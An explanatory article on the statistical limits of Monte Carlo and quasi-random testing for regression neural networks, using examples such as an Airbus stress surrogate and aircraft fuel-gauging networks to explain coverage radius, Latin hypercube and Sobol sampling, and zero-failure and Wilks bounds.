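# Why Monte Carlo testing of regression networks misses inputs between the sampled points

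## What a random test of a regression network checks

A regression network is a neural network that outputs continuous quantities, such as a stress, a mass or a distance, rather than class labels. Engineers often train one to stand in for a slow simulation. Ducoffe, Povéda and colleagues (2024), in *Surrogate Neural Networks Local Stability for Aircraft Predictive Maintenance*, describe a network from the aircraft maker Airbus that takes 216 numbers for the loads on an aircraft and predicts 81 stresses in its structure, which help to decide when parts need maintenance. A common way to check whether such a network can be trusted is to run it on many inputs and check the answers. In Monte Carlo testing, a random number generator picks those inputs. This method is simple and requires no knowledge of the network's internal workings, but it leaves every input between the sampled points untested.

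The network is a chain of small calculations. Each unit takes a weighted sum of its inputs, adds a constant and applies a fixed function to the result. A popular choice is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, defined as ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. The Airbus network has two layers of 165 such units. Training adjusts the weights and constants until the outputs come close to known answers on a set of examples. The resulting function is piecewise linear, made of flat pieces that meet along creases, and a crease can appear wherever the input to a unit's ReLU crosses zero.

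The input domain is the continuous set of inputs for which the network must work correctly. It is usually a box, with one permitted range per input. Two inputs give a rectangle, three give a block, and the Airbus network's 216 inputs give a 216-dimensional box.

### What a requirement demands

A requirement is a checkable statement that pairs a condition on the network's inputs with a condition on its outputs. *Enumerating Safe Regions in Deep Neural Networks with Provable Probabilistic Guarantees* (Marzari, Corsi and colleagues, 2023) gives a toy case with two inputs, each between 0 and 1, and one output that must never be negative. The input (1, 0) produces a negative output, so the requirement is false, whatever the outputs are elsewhere in the square. An input that violates the requirement is a counterexample, and the set of all counterexamples is the failure region. Four kinds of requirement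 are common for regression networks.

The simplest kind of requirement limits the network's output. ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for aircraft, uses small networks to score each possible steering action and takes the action with the lowest score. The scores are continuous, although the final choice is discrete. *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) illustrates this kind of requirement with one that keeps the score for doing nothing below a threshold when a slow intruder is more than 55,947 feet away and the system's own aircraft is flying fast.

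Other requirements compare the output with a correct answer. In *Verifying Inverse Model Neural Networks*, Sidrane, Katz and colleagues (2022) trained a network to estimate the mass of fuel in an aircraft tank from nine pressure readings and three components of acceleration. The quantity of interest is the largest gap between the true and estimated mass over the whole domain. Fuel mass, roll, pitch and air pressure vary within their ranges, sensor noise also varies, and a physical model converts each combination into the readings the network receives, so the possible readings do not form a simple box.

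Local stability limits how much the output can change when the input changes slightly. In the Airbus case, each of the 216 loads may vary by up to 5% of its value. A predicted stress with an absolute value above 10, in the network's normalised units, may then change by at most 5%, and a smaller one by at most 1 unit. A larger change in any of the 81 outputs violates the requirement. The requirement covers only the inputs in a small box around each chosen test point.

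Under a monotonicity requirement, the output must never fall, or must never rise, when a given input rises. The case study in *Formal Monotony Analysis of Neural Networks with Mixed Inputs* is a network that estimates an aircraft's braking distance. A natural requirement for such a network would be that a higher landing speed never shortens the estimate. A network could have a small error everywhere and still violate this requirement over a short range of speeds.

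A single network can be subject to several of these requirements at once. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports on an annual contest between tools that try to prove or disprove that networks meet their requirements. One of its benchmarks, from the manufacturer Collins Aerospace, contains three networks that estimate the remaining useful life of an aircraft component from sensor data. The requirements include stability under input changes of 5% to 40%, monotonicity under shifts of 5% to 20%, and "if-then" rules that the estimate must stay within an expected range when the inputs are within given ranges.

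### How the test runs

A Monte Carlo tester chooses a probability distribution over the input domain. The distribution can be uniform, so that regions of equal volume get equal weight, or it can approximate the inputs the network will receive in use. The tester then draws inputs independently from this distribution, runs the network on each and checks whether the output meets the requirement.

The work involved in a check depends on the requirement. Checking an output range takes only the network's output. Checking an error requirement also takes the correct output at every sampled input, which may mean running the simulation that the network replaces. Checking local stability or monotonicity means comparing pairs of inputs. Airbus used to assess local stability by random sampling around each point. Ducoffe and colleagues describe this practice as partial and demanding, since the samples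 had to cover the variation of a great many inputs evenly.

The test produces a list of inputs and results, from which the tester calculates the average error, the largest observed error and the number of failures. A single failure refutes the requirement, but a sample with no failures is harder to interpret.

### A network with a hidden failure

A network small enough to check by hand makes the difficulty concrete. It is a construction, not the product of training. It has ten inputs, each between 0 and 1, and for simplicity the correct output is 0 everywhere, so that the network's output is also its error. That error is

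e(x) = max(0, 1 − 2.5 · (|x₁ − c₁| + |x₂ − c₂| + … + |x₁₀ − c₁₀|)).

The centre c = (c₁, …, c₁₀) is a fixed point that the tester does not know, and each of its coordinates is between 0.4 and 0.6. The requirement is that e never exceeds 0.5.

A network with 21 ReLU units can compute this function. For any number z, |z| = ReLU(z) + ReLU(−z), because one of the two terms equals |z| and the other is zero. Each of the ten absolute differences therefore takes two units, ReLU(xᵢ − cᵢ) and ReLU(cᵢ − xᵢ), for a total of 20. One more unit adds the differences, multiplies the sum by −2.5, adds 1 and applies the outer maximum with zero. This network is tiny compared with the Airbus one, which has 330 hidden units.

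At x = c the error is 1, twice the permitted limit. It decreases in every direction, to 0.5 where the ten differences from c sum to 0.2 and to zero where they sum to 0.4. The failure region is the set of inputs where this sum is less than 0.2, which forms a ten-dimensional diamond around c. The whole bump fits inside the box because each cᵢ is at least 0.4 from both ends of its range.

The shape is contrived, but well-trained networks can contain similar bumps. Berner, Grohs and Voigtlaender (2022) point this out in *Learning ReLU networks to high uniform accuracy is intractable*, where they build their proofs on bumps that are zero outside a small cube.

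### Three claims that one test run may have to support

People who report a clean Monte Carlo test may want it to show that the average error is small, that failures are rare, or that no input fails. These are different claims, and not all of them are true of the example network.

The average error is the expected value of e(x) when x is drawn from the stated distribution. The bump occupies 0.8¹⁰/10! of the box, or about 3 × 10⁻⁸. Under a uniform distribution, the average error is one eleventh of that, about 2.7 × 10⁻⁹, so the network is almost perfect by this measure.

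"Failures are rare" means that an input drawn from the stated distribution has a low probability of lying in the failure region. In the example, this failure probability equals the volume of the diamond, 0.4¹⁰/10!, or about 2.9 × 10⁻¹¹. About 1 in 35,000 test runs of a million uniform draws each would hit a failure. In roughly 97 out of 100 runs, no draw would land anywhere on the bump, and every recorded error would be exactly zero.

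"No input fails" is still false, because c fails. This claim means that the largest value of e over the domain is at most 0.5, so it doesn't depend on any distribution. If it holds, the failure probability is zero under every distribution on the domain and the average error is at most 0.5. The converse is false, because the average error can be small even when e is large at some inputs, and a small failure probability doesn't limit how large e can be.

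The gap between average and peak error also occurs after ordinary training, without an adversary. Berner and colleagues trained a network on 1,000 uniformly drawn samples of a wavy function of one variable. Its average error was 0.0028 and its largest error was 0.19, nearly seventy times as much. This single illustrative example gives little evidence of how often so wide a gap occurs.

Random testing can also miss rare failures when the hardware varies instead of the inputs. Roy, Yoo and colleagues (2026), in *Targeted search shows that random-device testing underestimates worst-case error*, simulated neural networks that run partly on optical hardware and varied 32 hardware settings within their tolerances. They set a 1% error limit on a pressure that the networks predict. For 11 of the 39 models tested on this quantity, none of 1,000 random hardware settings broke the limit, but a deliberate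 search found a permitted setting that did. The study did not vary the networks' inputs, so it does not measure how regression networks fail between test inputs. But the same logic applies to inputs, because a random sample only estimates how often a network breaks a limit, and a deliberate search may still find a case where it does.

For a ReLU network and a uniform distribution over the box, a failure probability of exactly zero would mean that the output stays within its limits everywhere in the box. The output is continuous, so if it exceeds a limit at an interior point, it also exceeds that limit throughout a small neighbourhood, which has positive volume. But a sample with no failures can only give an upper bound above zero, and the example network's failure probability is below any bound that a million draws could justify.

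Some uses call for the strictest claim. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) reports that the European and US aviation regulators, EASA and the FAA, ask in their first guidance on AI for evidence of stable and robust behaviour across the entire operating domain, including edge cases and corner cases. A low average error over a test set does not provide that evidence.

### The argument in four premises

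The case against reading a clean sample as proof that no input fails runs as follows.

1. The requirement covers a continuum of inputs.
2. A finite sample checks finitely many of them.
3. Only an assumption about the network carries a result from a tested point to an untested one.
4. The number of points needed to make the gaps between them small grows exponentially with the number of inputs.

Therefore a clean sample does not establish that no input fails.

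Strictly, the possible inputs form a finite set rather than a continuum, because computers store numbers with finite precision. The common 32-bit format has about a billion numbers between 0 and 1, which gives the example network some 10⁹⁰ distinct inputs. Marzari and colleagues make the same allowance for machine precision and still treat the domain as continuous. Because 10⁹⁰ inputs are too many to test, finite precision affects only the wording of the first premise, and everything that depends on it still holds.

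The argument depends mostly on the third premise. Berner and colleagues begin by observing that a function can take any value between its samples unless something more is known about it. An assumption here can be a belief about smoothness based on the physics, or a fact derived from the weights, as in methods that prove statements about whole regions. Monte Carlo testing by itself uses neither. It records only inputs and outputs, and a list of a million zeros fits a network that is zero everywhere just as well as it fits the example network.

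The first three premises show that the sample alone is not a proof. The tester could respond by supplying the missing assumption and sampling densely enough to use it. The fourth premise is about how many points that would take. Suppose the tester learns that the error e can change by at most 2.5 times the sum of the absolute changes in the inputs. (Mathematicians call such a limit a Lipschitz constant.) Then a tested point with zero error guarantees an error of at most 0.5 at every input whose absolute differences from it sum to 0.2 or less. With one input, three well-placed points of this kind would cover the whole range from 0 to 1, but with ten inputs, a million points would cover less than 0.003% of the box.

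## How coverage shrinks as inputs are added

Covering the ten-input box in that example would take at least 35 billion points, even if the regions around them never overlapped. The steep rise from one input to ten comes from geometry alone, so the same counting applies to every network and every way of choosing test points.

### Coverage radius and covering number

The coverage radius of a set of tested points is the largest distance from any input in the domain to its nearest tested point. *Dispersion definition* (LaValle, 2020) describes it as the radius of the largest empty ball, meaning one centred in the domain with no tested point inside. *Covering of high-dimensional sets* (Zhigljavsky and Noonan, 2022) calls it the covering radius and lists "dispersion", "fill distance" and "minimax-distance criterion" as other names.

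*Quasi-Monte-Carlo Methods and the Dispersion of Point Sequences* (Rote and Tichy, 1996) restates Harald Niederreiter's result that a function's true maximum over the box can exceed its largest sampled value by at most the amount the function can change over one coverage radius. For a tester who knows how fast the error can change, a smaller radius therefore gives a tighter bound on the largest error.

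The covering number for a given radius r is the smallest number of points such that every input in the domain lies within r of at least one of them.

Both quantities depend on how distance is measured. From here on, each coordinate of an input ranges from 0 to 1, and the distance between two inputs is the largest difference in any single coordinate. The "ball" of radius r around a tested point is then a cube with sides of length 2r. Using straight-line distance would change the constants but not the exponential growth.

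### Why halving the radius takes 2ᵈ times as many points

With one input and a radius of 0.1, each point covers an interval of length 0.2, so five points at 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 cover the range from 0 to 1. With two inputs, each point covers a square with sides of 0.2, and covering the full range of both inputs takes 5 × 5 = 25 points. With d inputs, it takes 5ᵈ points. If the radius halves to 0.05, each input needs ten values, so the total rises to 10ᵈ, which is 2ᵈ times as many.

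No arrangement of the sampled points can stop coverage from shrinking as inputs are added. With d inputs, a cube with sides of 2r has a volume of (2r)ᵈ, so N cubes cover at most N × (2r)ᵈ of the box, and covering all of it takes at least (1/(2r))ᵈ cubes. Halving r divides the volume of each cube by 2ᵈ, which is 2 for one input, 1,024 for ten, about a million for twenty and about 10⁶⁵ for the 216 inputs of the Airbus network.

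In 1971, the mathematician A. G. Sukharev found the smallest possible coverage radius for N points. *Making good grids* (LaValle, 2020) explains the arrangement, which divides the box into equal cubes, with m along each axis, and places one point at the centre of each. The coverage radius is then 1/(2m). The best m is the d-th root of N, rounded down, and no other arrangement of N points has a smaller radius. For instance, nine points in a square go where each coordinate is 1/6, 1/2 or 5/6, and the radius is 1/6.

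Because the number of grid points along each input is rounded down to a whole number, many points can fail to reduce the coverage radius. *Improving Efficiency of Sampling-based Motion Planning via Message-Passing Monte Carlo* (2024) gives the example of 100 points in three dimensions, where the grid uses 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 and the other 36 do not reduce the radius. With ten inputs, a grid of 3¹⁰ = 59,049 points has a radius of 1/6, and reducing it to 1/8 takes 4¹⁰ = 1,048,576 points. A million points therefore cannot have a smaller coverage radius than 59,049 well-placed ones.

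With twenty inputs, each scaled from 0 to 1, a million test points can't achieve a smaller coverage radius than the 0.5 given by a single point at the centre of the box. The box has 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 corners, so at least two corners share a nearest test point. Those corners differ by 1 in some coordinate, so at least one of them is 0.5 or more away from the shared point, and the coverage radius is at least 0.5.

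### One million random points

Suppose a tester draws one million uniform points and counts an input as covered if a tested point is within 0.1 of it in every coordinate. With d inputs, each point covers at most 0.2ᵈ of the box, so the covered share is at most 1,000,000 × 0.2ᵈ, or 100% where this product exceeds 1. The table compares this bound with a regular grid that covers the whole box at the same radius.

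| Inputs (d) | Share covered by a million random points, at most | Grid points for full coverage (5ᵈ) | Random points to hit every grid cell, on average | Smallest radius possible with a million points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100% | 25 | 95 | 0.0005 |
| 5 | 100% | 3,125 | 27,000 | 0.033 |
| 10 | 10% | 9.8 million | 163 million | 0.17 |
| 20 | 1 in 10⁸ | 9.5 × 10¹³ | 3.1 × 10¹⁵ | 0.5 |
| 216 | 1 in 10¹⁴⁵ | 9.5 × 10¹⁵⁰ | 3.3 × 10¹⁵³ | 0.5 |

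At d = 5, an input well inside the box has an average of 320 tested points within reach. An input at a corner averages only ten, because most of the cube around it lies outside the box. Even so, a given corner would go uncovered in only about 1 run in 22,000, so a million points cover practically the whole box.

At d = 10 the cubes cover at most 10% of the box, and the expected share is only about 6% because many cubes stick out of the box and some overlap. By d = 20 the covered share is negligible, and a thousand times as many points would raise it only to about 1 in 100,000.

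### Why random points need more than a grid

Random draws land in some cells repeatedly and leave others empty, whereas a grid puts exactly one point in each cell. Suppose a tester of a five-input network has hit all but one of the 3,125 cells. Each new draw has a 1 in 3,125 chance of landing in the last cell, so hitting it takes another 3,125 draws on average, as many as the whole grid has points. This is the coupon collector's problem, and hitting all M cells takes about M × (ln M + 0.58) draws on average.

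*Expected dispersion of uniformly distributed points* (2019) uses the same argument to show that n random points leave an empty box with an expected volume of at least log(n)/(9n). For a fixed number of inputs, well-placed points can keep the volume of the largest empty box to a constant multiple of 1/n.

Even when random points hit every cell, they give weaker coverage than the grid. A random point can land at the edge of its cell, almost 0.2 away from an input at the opposite edge. With the grid, every input is within 0.1 of a point because the points are at the centres of the cells.

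The difference between grid and random points looks smaller when measured by the radius instead of the number of points. In straight-line distance, *Deterministic Sampling-Based Motion Planning* (2015) gives the radius of a Sukharev grid as (√d/2) × N^(−1/d). For random points, *UVIP* (2021), a paper on evaluating reinforcement learning, gives an upper limit on the expected radius that is proportional to √d × (log N/N)^(1/d). The extra factor of log N is inside a d-th root, so with ten inputs and a million points it comes to only about 1.3. Random placement is a fairly small part of the problem, since even the best possible placement leaves large gaps.

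The gaps in a particular sample are also hard to measure. Wessing (2017), in *Experimental Analysis of a Generalized Stratified Sampling Algorithm for Hypercubes*, describes an exact algorithm for the straight-line coverage radius whose running time grows like (dN)^⌊d/2⌋ for d inputs and N points. For ten inputs and a million points, that is on the order of 10³⁵ steps. Probing the box at random takes less computation but gives only a lower limit on the radius, because the probes can miss the largest gap.

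Covering most of the box takes far fewer points than covering all of it. Zhigljavsky and Noonan examine a design of 512 points for ten inputs that range from −1 to 1. In straight-line distance, 99.9% of this cube is within 1.35 of a point, but covering all of it takes a radius of 2.12. By the scaling rule above, covering the whole cube with a radius of 1.35 would take very roughly a hundred times as many points. For 50 inputs, they find that random points cover more of the cube when they all come from a smaller cube in the middle, although this leaves the corners even further from any test.

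### Latin hypercube sampling

Engineers often replace plain random draws with samples that are spread more evenly. *A Comparison of Three Methods for Selecting Values of Input Variables* (McKay, Beckman and Conover, 1979) introduced one such method, Latin hypercube sampling.

1. Divide the range of each input into n equal intervals.
2. For each input, put the n intervals in a random order, independently of the other inputs.
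3. Build the first point from the first interval in each list, the second point from the second interval, and so on.
4. Choose a random position inside each of these intervals.

A Latin hypercube sample divides the range of each input into as many equal intervals as there are points, and each interval contains exactly one point. *Latin Hypercubes and Space-filling Designs* (Lin and Tang, 2022) gives an example with five points and three inputs. The values of the first input are 0.93, 0.76, 0.12, 0.57 and 0.32, one in each fifth of the range.

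Latin hypercube sampling has an advantage over a grid when a failure depends on one input alone. A grid of 5¹⁰ points over ten inputs tests only five values of each input, so it would miss a failure in a narrow band between two of them. A Latin hypercube sample of a million points tests a million values of each input. It is certain to find the failure if the band covers at least two millionths of the input's range and the network fails throughout the band, whatever the other inputs are.

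Latin hypercube sampling also improves estimates of averages. Lin and Tang quote a theorem by Michael Stein that separates a function into main effects, which each depend on one input, and a remainder that depends on combinations of inputs. For large samples, Latin hypercube sampling removes the main effects' contribution to the variance of the estimated average, leaving only the variance from the remainder (Drew and Homem-de-Mello). A sum such as x₁ + x₂ + … + x₁₀ has no remainder, so the gain is very large.

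Almost all the variance of the bump in the example network is in the remainder, because the error is above zero only when all ten inputs are close to c at once. Main effects account for about a millionth of it. Latin hypercube sampling also does not make a hit more likely, because each point, taken by itself, is uniform over the box. A million such points produce the same expected number of failures as a million independent draws, so the chance of finding the bump's failure region is still no better than about 1 in 35,000.

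Points can be evenly spaced along each axis but unevenly spread through the box. When Lin and Tang's five-point sample is plotted by its first two inputs, the points lie roughly along a diagonal and leave much of the square empty. Designs that start from an orthogonal array, a table that balances combinations of values, spread points evenly across small groups of inputs. In one of Lin and Tang's examples, which has nine points and four inputs, plotting any two inputs on a 3 × 3 grid puts exactly one point in each cell.

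The number of points needed grows exponentially with the number of inputs that must be covered together. If each input's range is divided into s intervals, filling every cell for every group of r inputs takes at least sʳ points, and filling every cell of the full d-dimensional box takes at least sᵈ. Lin and Tang call good coverage of an entire high-dimensional space with limited points "a very ambitious, if not hopeless, undertaking" and recommend designs that fill the low-dimensional projections.

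### Sobol sequences

A Sobol sequence is a list of points that a fixed, non-random rule spreads evenly from the start. For the first input, the rule writes the numbers 1, 2, 3, 4 in binary as 1, 10, 11, 100, reverses the digits and puts them after a binary point. This gives 0.1, 0.01, 0.11 and 0.001, or 1/2, 1/4, 3/4 and 1/8. Later values fill the gaps between earlier ones. For each further input, the rule first replaces every binary digit with the sum of a fixed selection of the original digits, reduced to 0 if even and 1 if odd. The selections differ between inputs, so the coordinates do not repeat one another.

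In two dimensions, if the square is divided into 16 vertical strips, each strip contains exactly one of the first 16 points (counting from zero). The same is true for 16 horizontal strips and for the cells of 4 × 4, 2 × 8 and 8 × 2 grids. Each of these divisions halves the sides of the square four times in total, which gives 2⁴ = 16 cells.

A fixed number of test points covers the input space more coarsely as inputs are added. If every cell must contain a point, about a million points (2²⁰) allow the space to be halved at most 20 times. With two inputs, each input's range can be halved ten times, which gives cells 1/1,024 of the range wide. With ten inputs, each range can be halved twice, so the cells are 1/4 of the range wide. With twenty inputs, each range can be halved only once. With 216 inputs, only 20 of the ranges can be halved, and each cell spans the full range of the other 196 inputs.

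Sobol sequences are low-discrepancy sequences. Rote and Tichy define discrepancy as the largest gap between the share of points in a box and the volume of that box, over all boxes with sides parallel to the axes. Low discrepancy limits the error of an estimated average for suitably smooth functions. For a fixed number of inputs, this error limit falls almost in proportion to 1/N, where N is the number of points, whereas the typical error of a plain random sample falls like 1/√N. But the limit also includes log N raised to a power that grows with the number of inputs. Owen adds that some constructions aren't especially even until the number of points is on the order of d², where d is the number of inputs. For 216 inputs, d² is about 47,000.

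Low discrepancy puts only a weak limit on the largest gap. *Relating dispersion and discrepancy* (LaValle, 2020) shows that, for d inputs, the coverage radius is at most the d-th root of the discrepancy. With ten inputs, an excellent discrepancy of 0.001 guarantees only that the radius is at most about 0.5. A small radius doesn't imply low discrepancy, since a regular grid has both a small radius and a high discrepancy.

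Mitchell (1990) proved in *Error estimates arising from certain pseudorandom sequences in a quasirandom search method* that Halton sequences, which are closely related to Sobol sequences, reach the best possible rate for the radius. That rate is N^(−1/d) (LaValle, 2020, *Dispersion bounds*), and a plain grid also reaches it. Sukharev's lower limit applies to every set of N points, including Latin hypercube, Sobol and random samples.

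Comparisons at realistic sample sizes agree with the theory. *Improving exploration strategies in large dimensions and rate of convergence* (2022) measures how much of the box 1,024 points cover. With ten inputs, Sobol points cover slightly more than uniform random points, and with twenty the advantage shrinks. Noonan and Zhigljavsky (2020), in *Covering of high-dimensional cubes and quantization*, conclude that low-discrepancy sequences cover high-dimensional cubes poorly unless the number of points is enormous.

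### When the inputs have fewer real dimensions

The table is based on the assumption that all inputs can vary independently and are equally important. This is rarely true of real problems, which is the best reason to doubt that the table describes them.

Without sensor noise, the physical model behind the fuel-tank network produces all twelve of the network's readings from four quantities. A grid with five values of each quantity has 5⁴ = 625 points, while the same grid over twelve independent readings would have 5¹², or about 244 million. Covering the four quantities to within 0.1 of their ranges does not necessarily cover the readings to within 0.1, because the physical model may stretch some distances. But a tester who knows how much it stretches them can account for this and still use fewer points.

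To use this saving, the tester needs a rule that generates every permitted input from a few quantities, and some assurance that the network will receive no others. Data that look low-dimensional are not enough, because a thousand recorded flights may lie close to a four-dimensional surface without showing where the surface goes between or beyond them. Sensor noise also moves readings off the surface in all twelve directions. If the noise is small compared with the coverage radius, the tester can allow for it by making the radius slightly larger, but a broken sensor can move a reading much further.

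Failures may also depend on only a few inputs. Suppose a network fails whenever three particular inputs are all in the top tenth of their ranges. This region takes up a thousandth of the box whether the network has three inputs or 216, and a million uniform draws would hit it about a thousand times.

A theorem in *An upper bound on the minimal dispersion* (2017) makes a broader version of this point. For any fixed volume, there are point sets that hit every axis-parallel box of at least that volume, and their size grows only with the logarithm of the number of inputs. (The word "dispersion" here means the volume of the largest empty box, as in Trödler (2025), *Lower bounds on the minimal dispersion of point sets via cover-free families*, and not the coverage radius.)

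The theorem is compatible with the table because a box with a fixed share of the volume becomes very wide in high dimensions. With twenty inputs, a cube that holds 1% of the volume has sides of 0.79, while a cube with sides of 0.2 holds about 10⁻¹⁴ of the volume. Good coverage in this sense helps testers find failures that occupy a large volume, but it is little help in finding a failure that occurs only when ten inputs fall in particular ranges at the same time, like the one in the example network.

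The network may respond mainly to a few inputs, or to a few weighted sums of them. Researchers who estimate averages use the term "effective dimension" for roughly the number of inputs that account for nearly all of a function's variance. *Exploring multi-dimensional spaces* (2015) classifies its test functions by effective dimension when it compares random, Latin hypercube and Sobol samples. This is sensible for averages, since a part of the function with almost no variance hardly affects the result.

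An input's share of the output variance can mislead a tester about the largest error. If a network computes x₁ + x₂ exactly except for the example's bump, those two inputs account for all but about three billionths of the output variance, yet the error at c is still 1. To ignore the other inputs safely, the tester needs a limit on how much they can change the error anywhere in the box.

Sometimes the weights provide such a limit. The first layer of the Airbus network turns 216 loads into 165 weighted sums, and everything after that depends only on those sums. The loads can therefore change in at least 51 independent directions without affecting the output. This holds exactly, but it leaves up to 165 dimensions, and a grid with five values in each would still have about 10¹¹⁵ points. If the requirement limits the network's error, the tester would also need to know something about the correct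 stresses, which may vary in directions that the network ignores.

None of this changes a requirement that covers the whole box. "The error never exceeds 0.5 for any loads within these ranges" includes combinations of loads that no aircraft has recorded, and it is false if the error exceeds 0.5 at any of them. Engineers can replace it with a requirement over a smaller set if they can describe that set and check that each new input belongs to it before they rely on the network's output. Without that check, the network can still receive any input in the box, even though the tests cover only the inputs that the engineers expect.

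## What a sample without failures proves

When a network has twenty inputs, a million random draws leave nearly all of the input box unexplored. If none of them fails, they still give a reliable upper limit on the failure probability, which is the chance that an input drawn from the tester's distribution fails. The limit doesn't show where any failures are.

### Why the number of inputs does not matter

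Each random draw fails with probability p, like a toss of a biased coin. The observed share of failures in N independent draws typically differs from p by about √(p(1 − p)/N). This formula does not depend on the number of inputs, so it is the same for a network with 216 inputs as for a network with one. Similarly, an estimated average error is typically off by about σ/√N, where σ is the standard deviation of the error over the distribution.

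Radoslaw Zakrzewski, an engineer who worked on aircraft fuel systems, points out in *Method and apparatus for randomized verification of neural nets* (2004) that four times as many draws halve the typical error, whether a network has 1, 10 or 100 inputs. By his calculation, checking a grid of 21 values per input would take over 400 billion years for a network with 20 inputs, at 20 million points a second.

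Opinion polls work on the same principle. A poll of 1,000 people estimates a party's share of the vote about as well in a large country as in a small town. But the pollster doesn't speak to most voters, so they can't rule out that one of them holds a view nobody in the sample shares.

The failure region can lie anywhere in the large part of the input box that is far from every tested point, but a million random draws are likely to miss it only if its probability is small. If it held 1% of the probability, each draw would have a 1% chance of landing in it, and at least one of the million almost certainly would.

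A sample without failures needs a separate calculation because the formula for the typical error does not help. If the tester substitutes the observed failure share of zero for p, the formula gives an error of zero, as if the sample had determined p exactly.

### The zero-failure bound

If each draw fails with probability p, then N independent draws all pass with probability (1 − p)ᴺ. If p were 1%, 300 draws would all pass only about 5% of the time. So after 300 draws without a failure, a tester can say with 95% confidence that p is at most 1%.

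For the general case, let δ be the risk that the tester accepts of being misled by luck, which is 0.05 for 95% confidence. Setting (1 − p)ᴺ equal to δ and solving for p gives the upper limit

p = 1 − δ^(1/N) ≈ ln(1/δ)/N.

Since ln(1/0.05) is about 3, the upper limit on p at 95% confidence is about 3/N, which statisticians call the rule of three. A million draws without a failure show, at that confidence, that p is at most about 3 in a million. Showing that p is below 10⁻⁹ takes about 3 billion draws without a failure.

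Greater confidence requires comparatively few extra draws. Reducing δ from 0.05 to one in a million raises the 3 in the formula to only 13.8, whereas reducing the limit on p by a factor of ten always takes ten times as many draws.

The limit is an upper bound on p, not an estimate of it. After a million draws without a failure on the ten-input example network, the limit is about 100,000 times the true failure probability. The limit is correct even though the network fails at c.

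The 95% confidence level means that if p were above the limit, a run of this length without failures would happen less than 5% of the time. It is not the probability that p is below the limit. To calculate that probability, the tester needs a prior distribution, which describes how likely each value of p seemed before the test.

Zakrzewski works through the case where every value of p from 0 to 1 is equally likely before sampling. After N draws without a failure, the probability that the next draw fails is then 1/(N + 2), or about one in a million after a million draws. He considers this prior very conservative, because it treats a network that fails on 95% of inputs as just as likely as one that fails on 5%. A prior can also be too optimistic. If it gives zero probability to values of p above 0.001, the estimated failure probability cannot exceed 0.001, however many failures are observed.

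### When some draws fail

A tester who has seen failures can still bound the failure probability p with Hoeffding's inequality, which applies to any number of observed failures. The probability that p exceeds the observed share of failures by ε or more is at most exp(−2Nε²), so adding √(ln(1/δ)/(2N)) to the observed share gives an upper bound on p at confidence 1 − δ.

Suppose that 20 of a million draws fail. Hoeffding's inequality adds about 1,220 in a million to the observed share of 20 in a million. The bound is loose because the inequality also has to hold for p near one half, where the observed share varies most.

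Chernoff bounds can be tighter when the failure probability p is small. *Scalable Quantitative Verification For Deep Neural Networks* (Baluta, Chua and colleagues, 2020) uses a form in which the observed share of failures in N draws falls short of p by η or more with probability at most exp(−Nη²/(2p)). For 20 failures in a million draws, this gives an upper limit of 34 in a million, while an exact binomial calculation gives 29. The exact limit is 4.7 in a million for one failure and 6.3 for two.

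The number of draws needed depends heavily on the formula used. Under Hoeffding's inequality, a limit ten times as tight takes a hundred times as many draws. Baluta and colleagues calculate that estimating the failure share directly to within 0.001, at 99% confidence, would take over 55 million draws. At 70.9 milliseconds per run for a 152-layer network, that is more than 1,083 hours on a graphics processor. Their tool, PROVERO, instead checks only whether the failure share is below a chosen threshold, and varies its internal settings to reach an answer with fewer draws.

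### The largest of 59 outputs

A tester without a fixed limit can take one from the sample using a method found by the statistician Samuel Wilks, which works for any continuous distribution of outputs. In the best-known case, the tester makes 59 draws and uses the largest output as the limit. Each output has a 95% chance of being below the 95th percentile, so the chance that all 59 are below it is 0.95⁵⁹, or just under 5%. The largest therefore exceeds the 95th percentile with 95% confidence.

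The zero-failure bound also applies when a failure is defined as an output above the largest value seen. Using the largest output as an upper limit on the 99th percentile takes 299 draws for 95% confidence and 459 for 99% confidence. Both numbers are in the table of sample sizes in *Probabilistic risk bounds for the characterization of radiological contamination* (2017). For the 95th percentile at 95% confidence, the tester can use the second-largest of 93 outputs instead of the largest of 59, as OpenTURNS's *Estimation of a quantile by Wilks’ method* notes. This takes more runs but gives a limit that varies less from one sample to the next.

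*Wilks' formula applied to computational tools* reports that the method has become popular in the nuclear industry because it is simple and fits established regulation. Analysts run a slow reactor simulation a few dozen times and compare the largest result with a safety limit.

The largest sampled output is still only a lower bound on the true maximum, because up to 5% of inputs may give outputs that are higher by any amount. In the example network, the largest of 59 sampled errors would almost certainly be zero. Zero is a correct upper limit on the 95th percentile of the error, but the true maximum is 1.

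*Remarks on the statistical aspects of the safety analysis* (2013) shows how much the largest value in a sample can vary. Its first sample of 59 runs had a maximum of about 45. In 1,000 further samples of 59, the maxima ranged from 22.04 to 132.27, and 234 of them were above 45. Before either sample is drawn, the second has an even chance of having the larger maximum, so 234 in 1,000 suggests that the first maximum was fairly high. *Statistical considerations on safety analysis* calls this variability a remarkable weakness of the method. The variability does not contradict Wilks's result, which concerns a percentile, but it is a good reason not to call the largest of 59 runs a worst case.

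More runs reduce the share of outputs that may lie outside the sampled range, but don't eliminate it. *Remarks on statistical aspects of safety analysis of complex systems* considers the interval from the lowest to the highest of 100 outputs, which contains at least 95.3% of the distribution with 95% confidence. Up to 4.7% of further outputs may fall outside this interval, and some of those may exceed the safety limit.

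A network with many outputs needs more draws if the tester wants a separate limit for each output. For the 81 stresses of the Airbus network, 59 draws give 95% confidence in any one limit, but less confidence that all 81 hold together. Dividing the 5% risk equally among the outputs raises the number of draws to 145. The tester can avoid the extra draws by fixing the limits in advance and counting a draw as a failure if any of the 81 stresses breaks its limit, because each draw then has a single pass-or-fail result.

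*SAVER* (2024), a toolbox for sampling-based checks of neural networks, also lets the tester adjust the limit. It tests whether the outputs stay within a given set with a required probability. If they don't, it can alter the set until they do.

### How many draws an aircraft network needs

Zakrzewski's target for a fuel-gauging network was a failure probability of 10⁻⁹, a typical requirement in civil aviation. He first used a Chernoff bound, which, like Hoeffding's inequality, holds for any number of failures. With δ also set to 10⁻⁹, this bound requires about 10¹⁹ draws. At one microsecond each, they would take more than 300,000 years on one processor.

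Because a tester would reject the network after any failure, Zakrzewski then considered only samples without failures. The zero-failure bound reduces the number of draws to about 2 × 10¹⁰, which take less than six hours. In his 2004 conference paper on the method, *Randomized approach to verification of neural networks*, he concludes that, on the computers of the time, it is a viable alternative to checking a grid.

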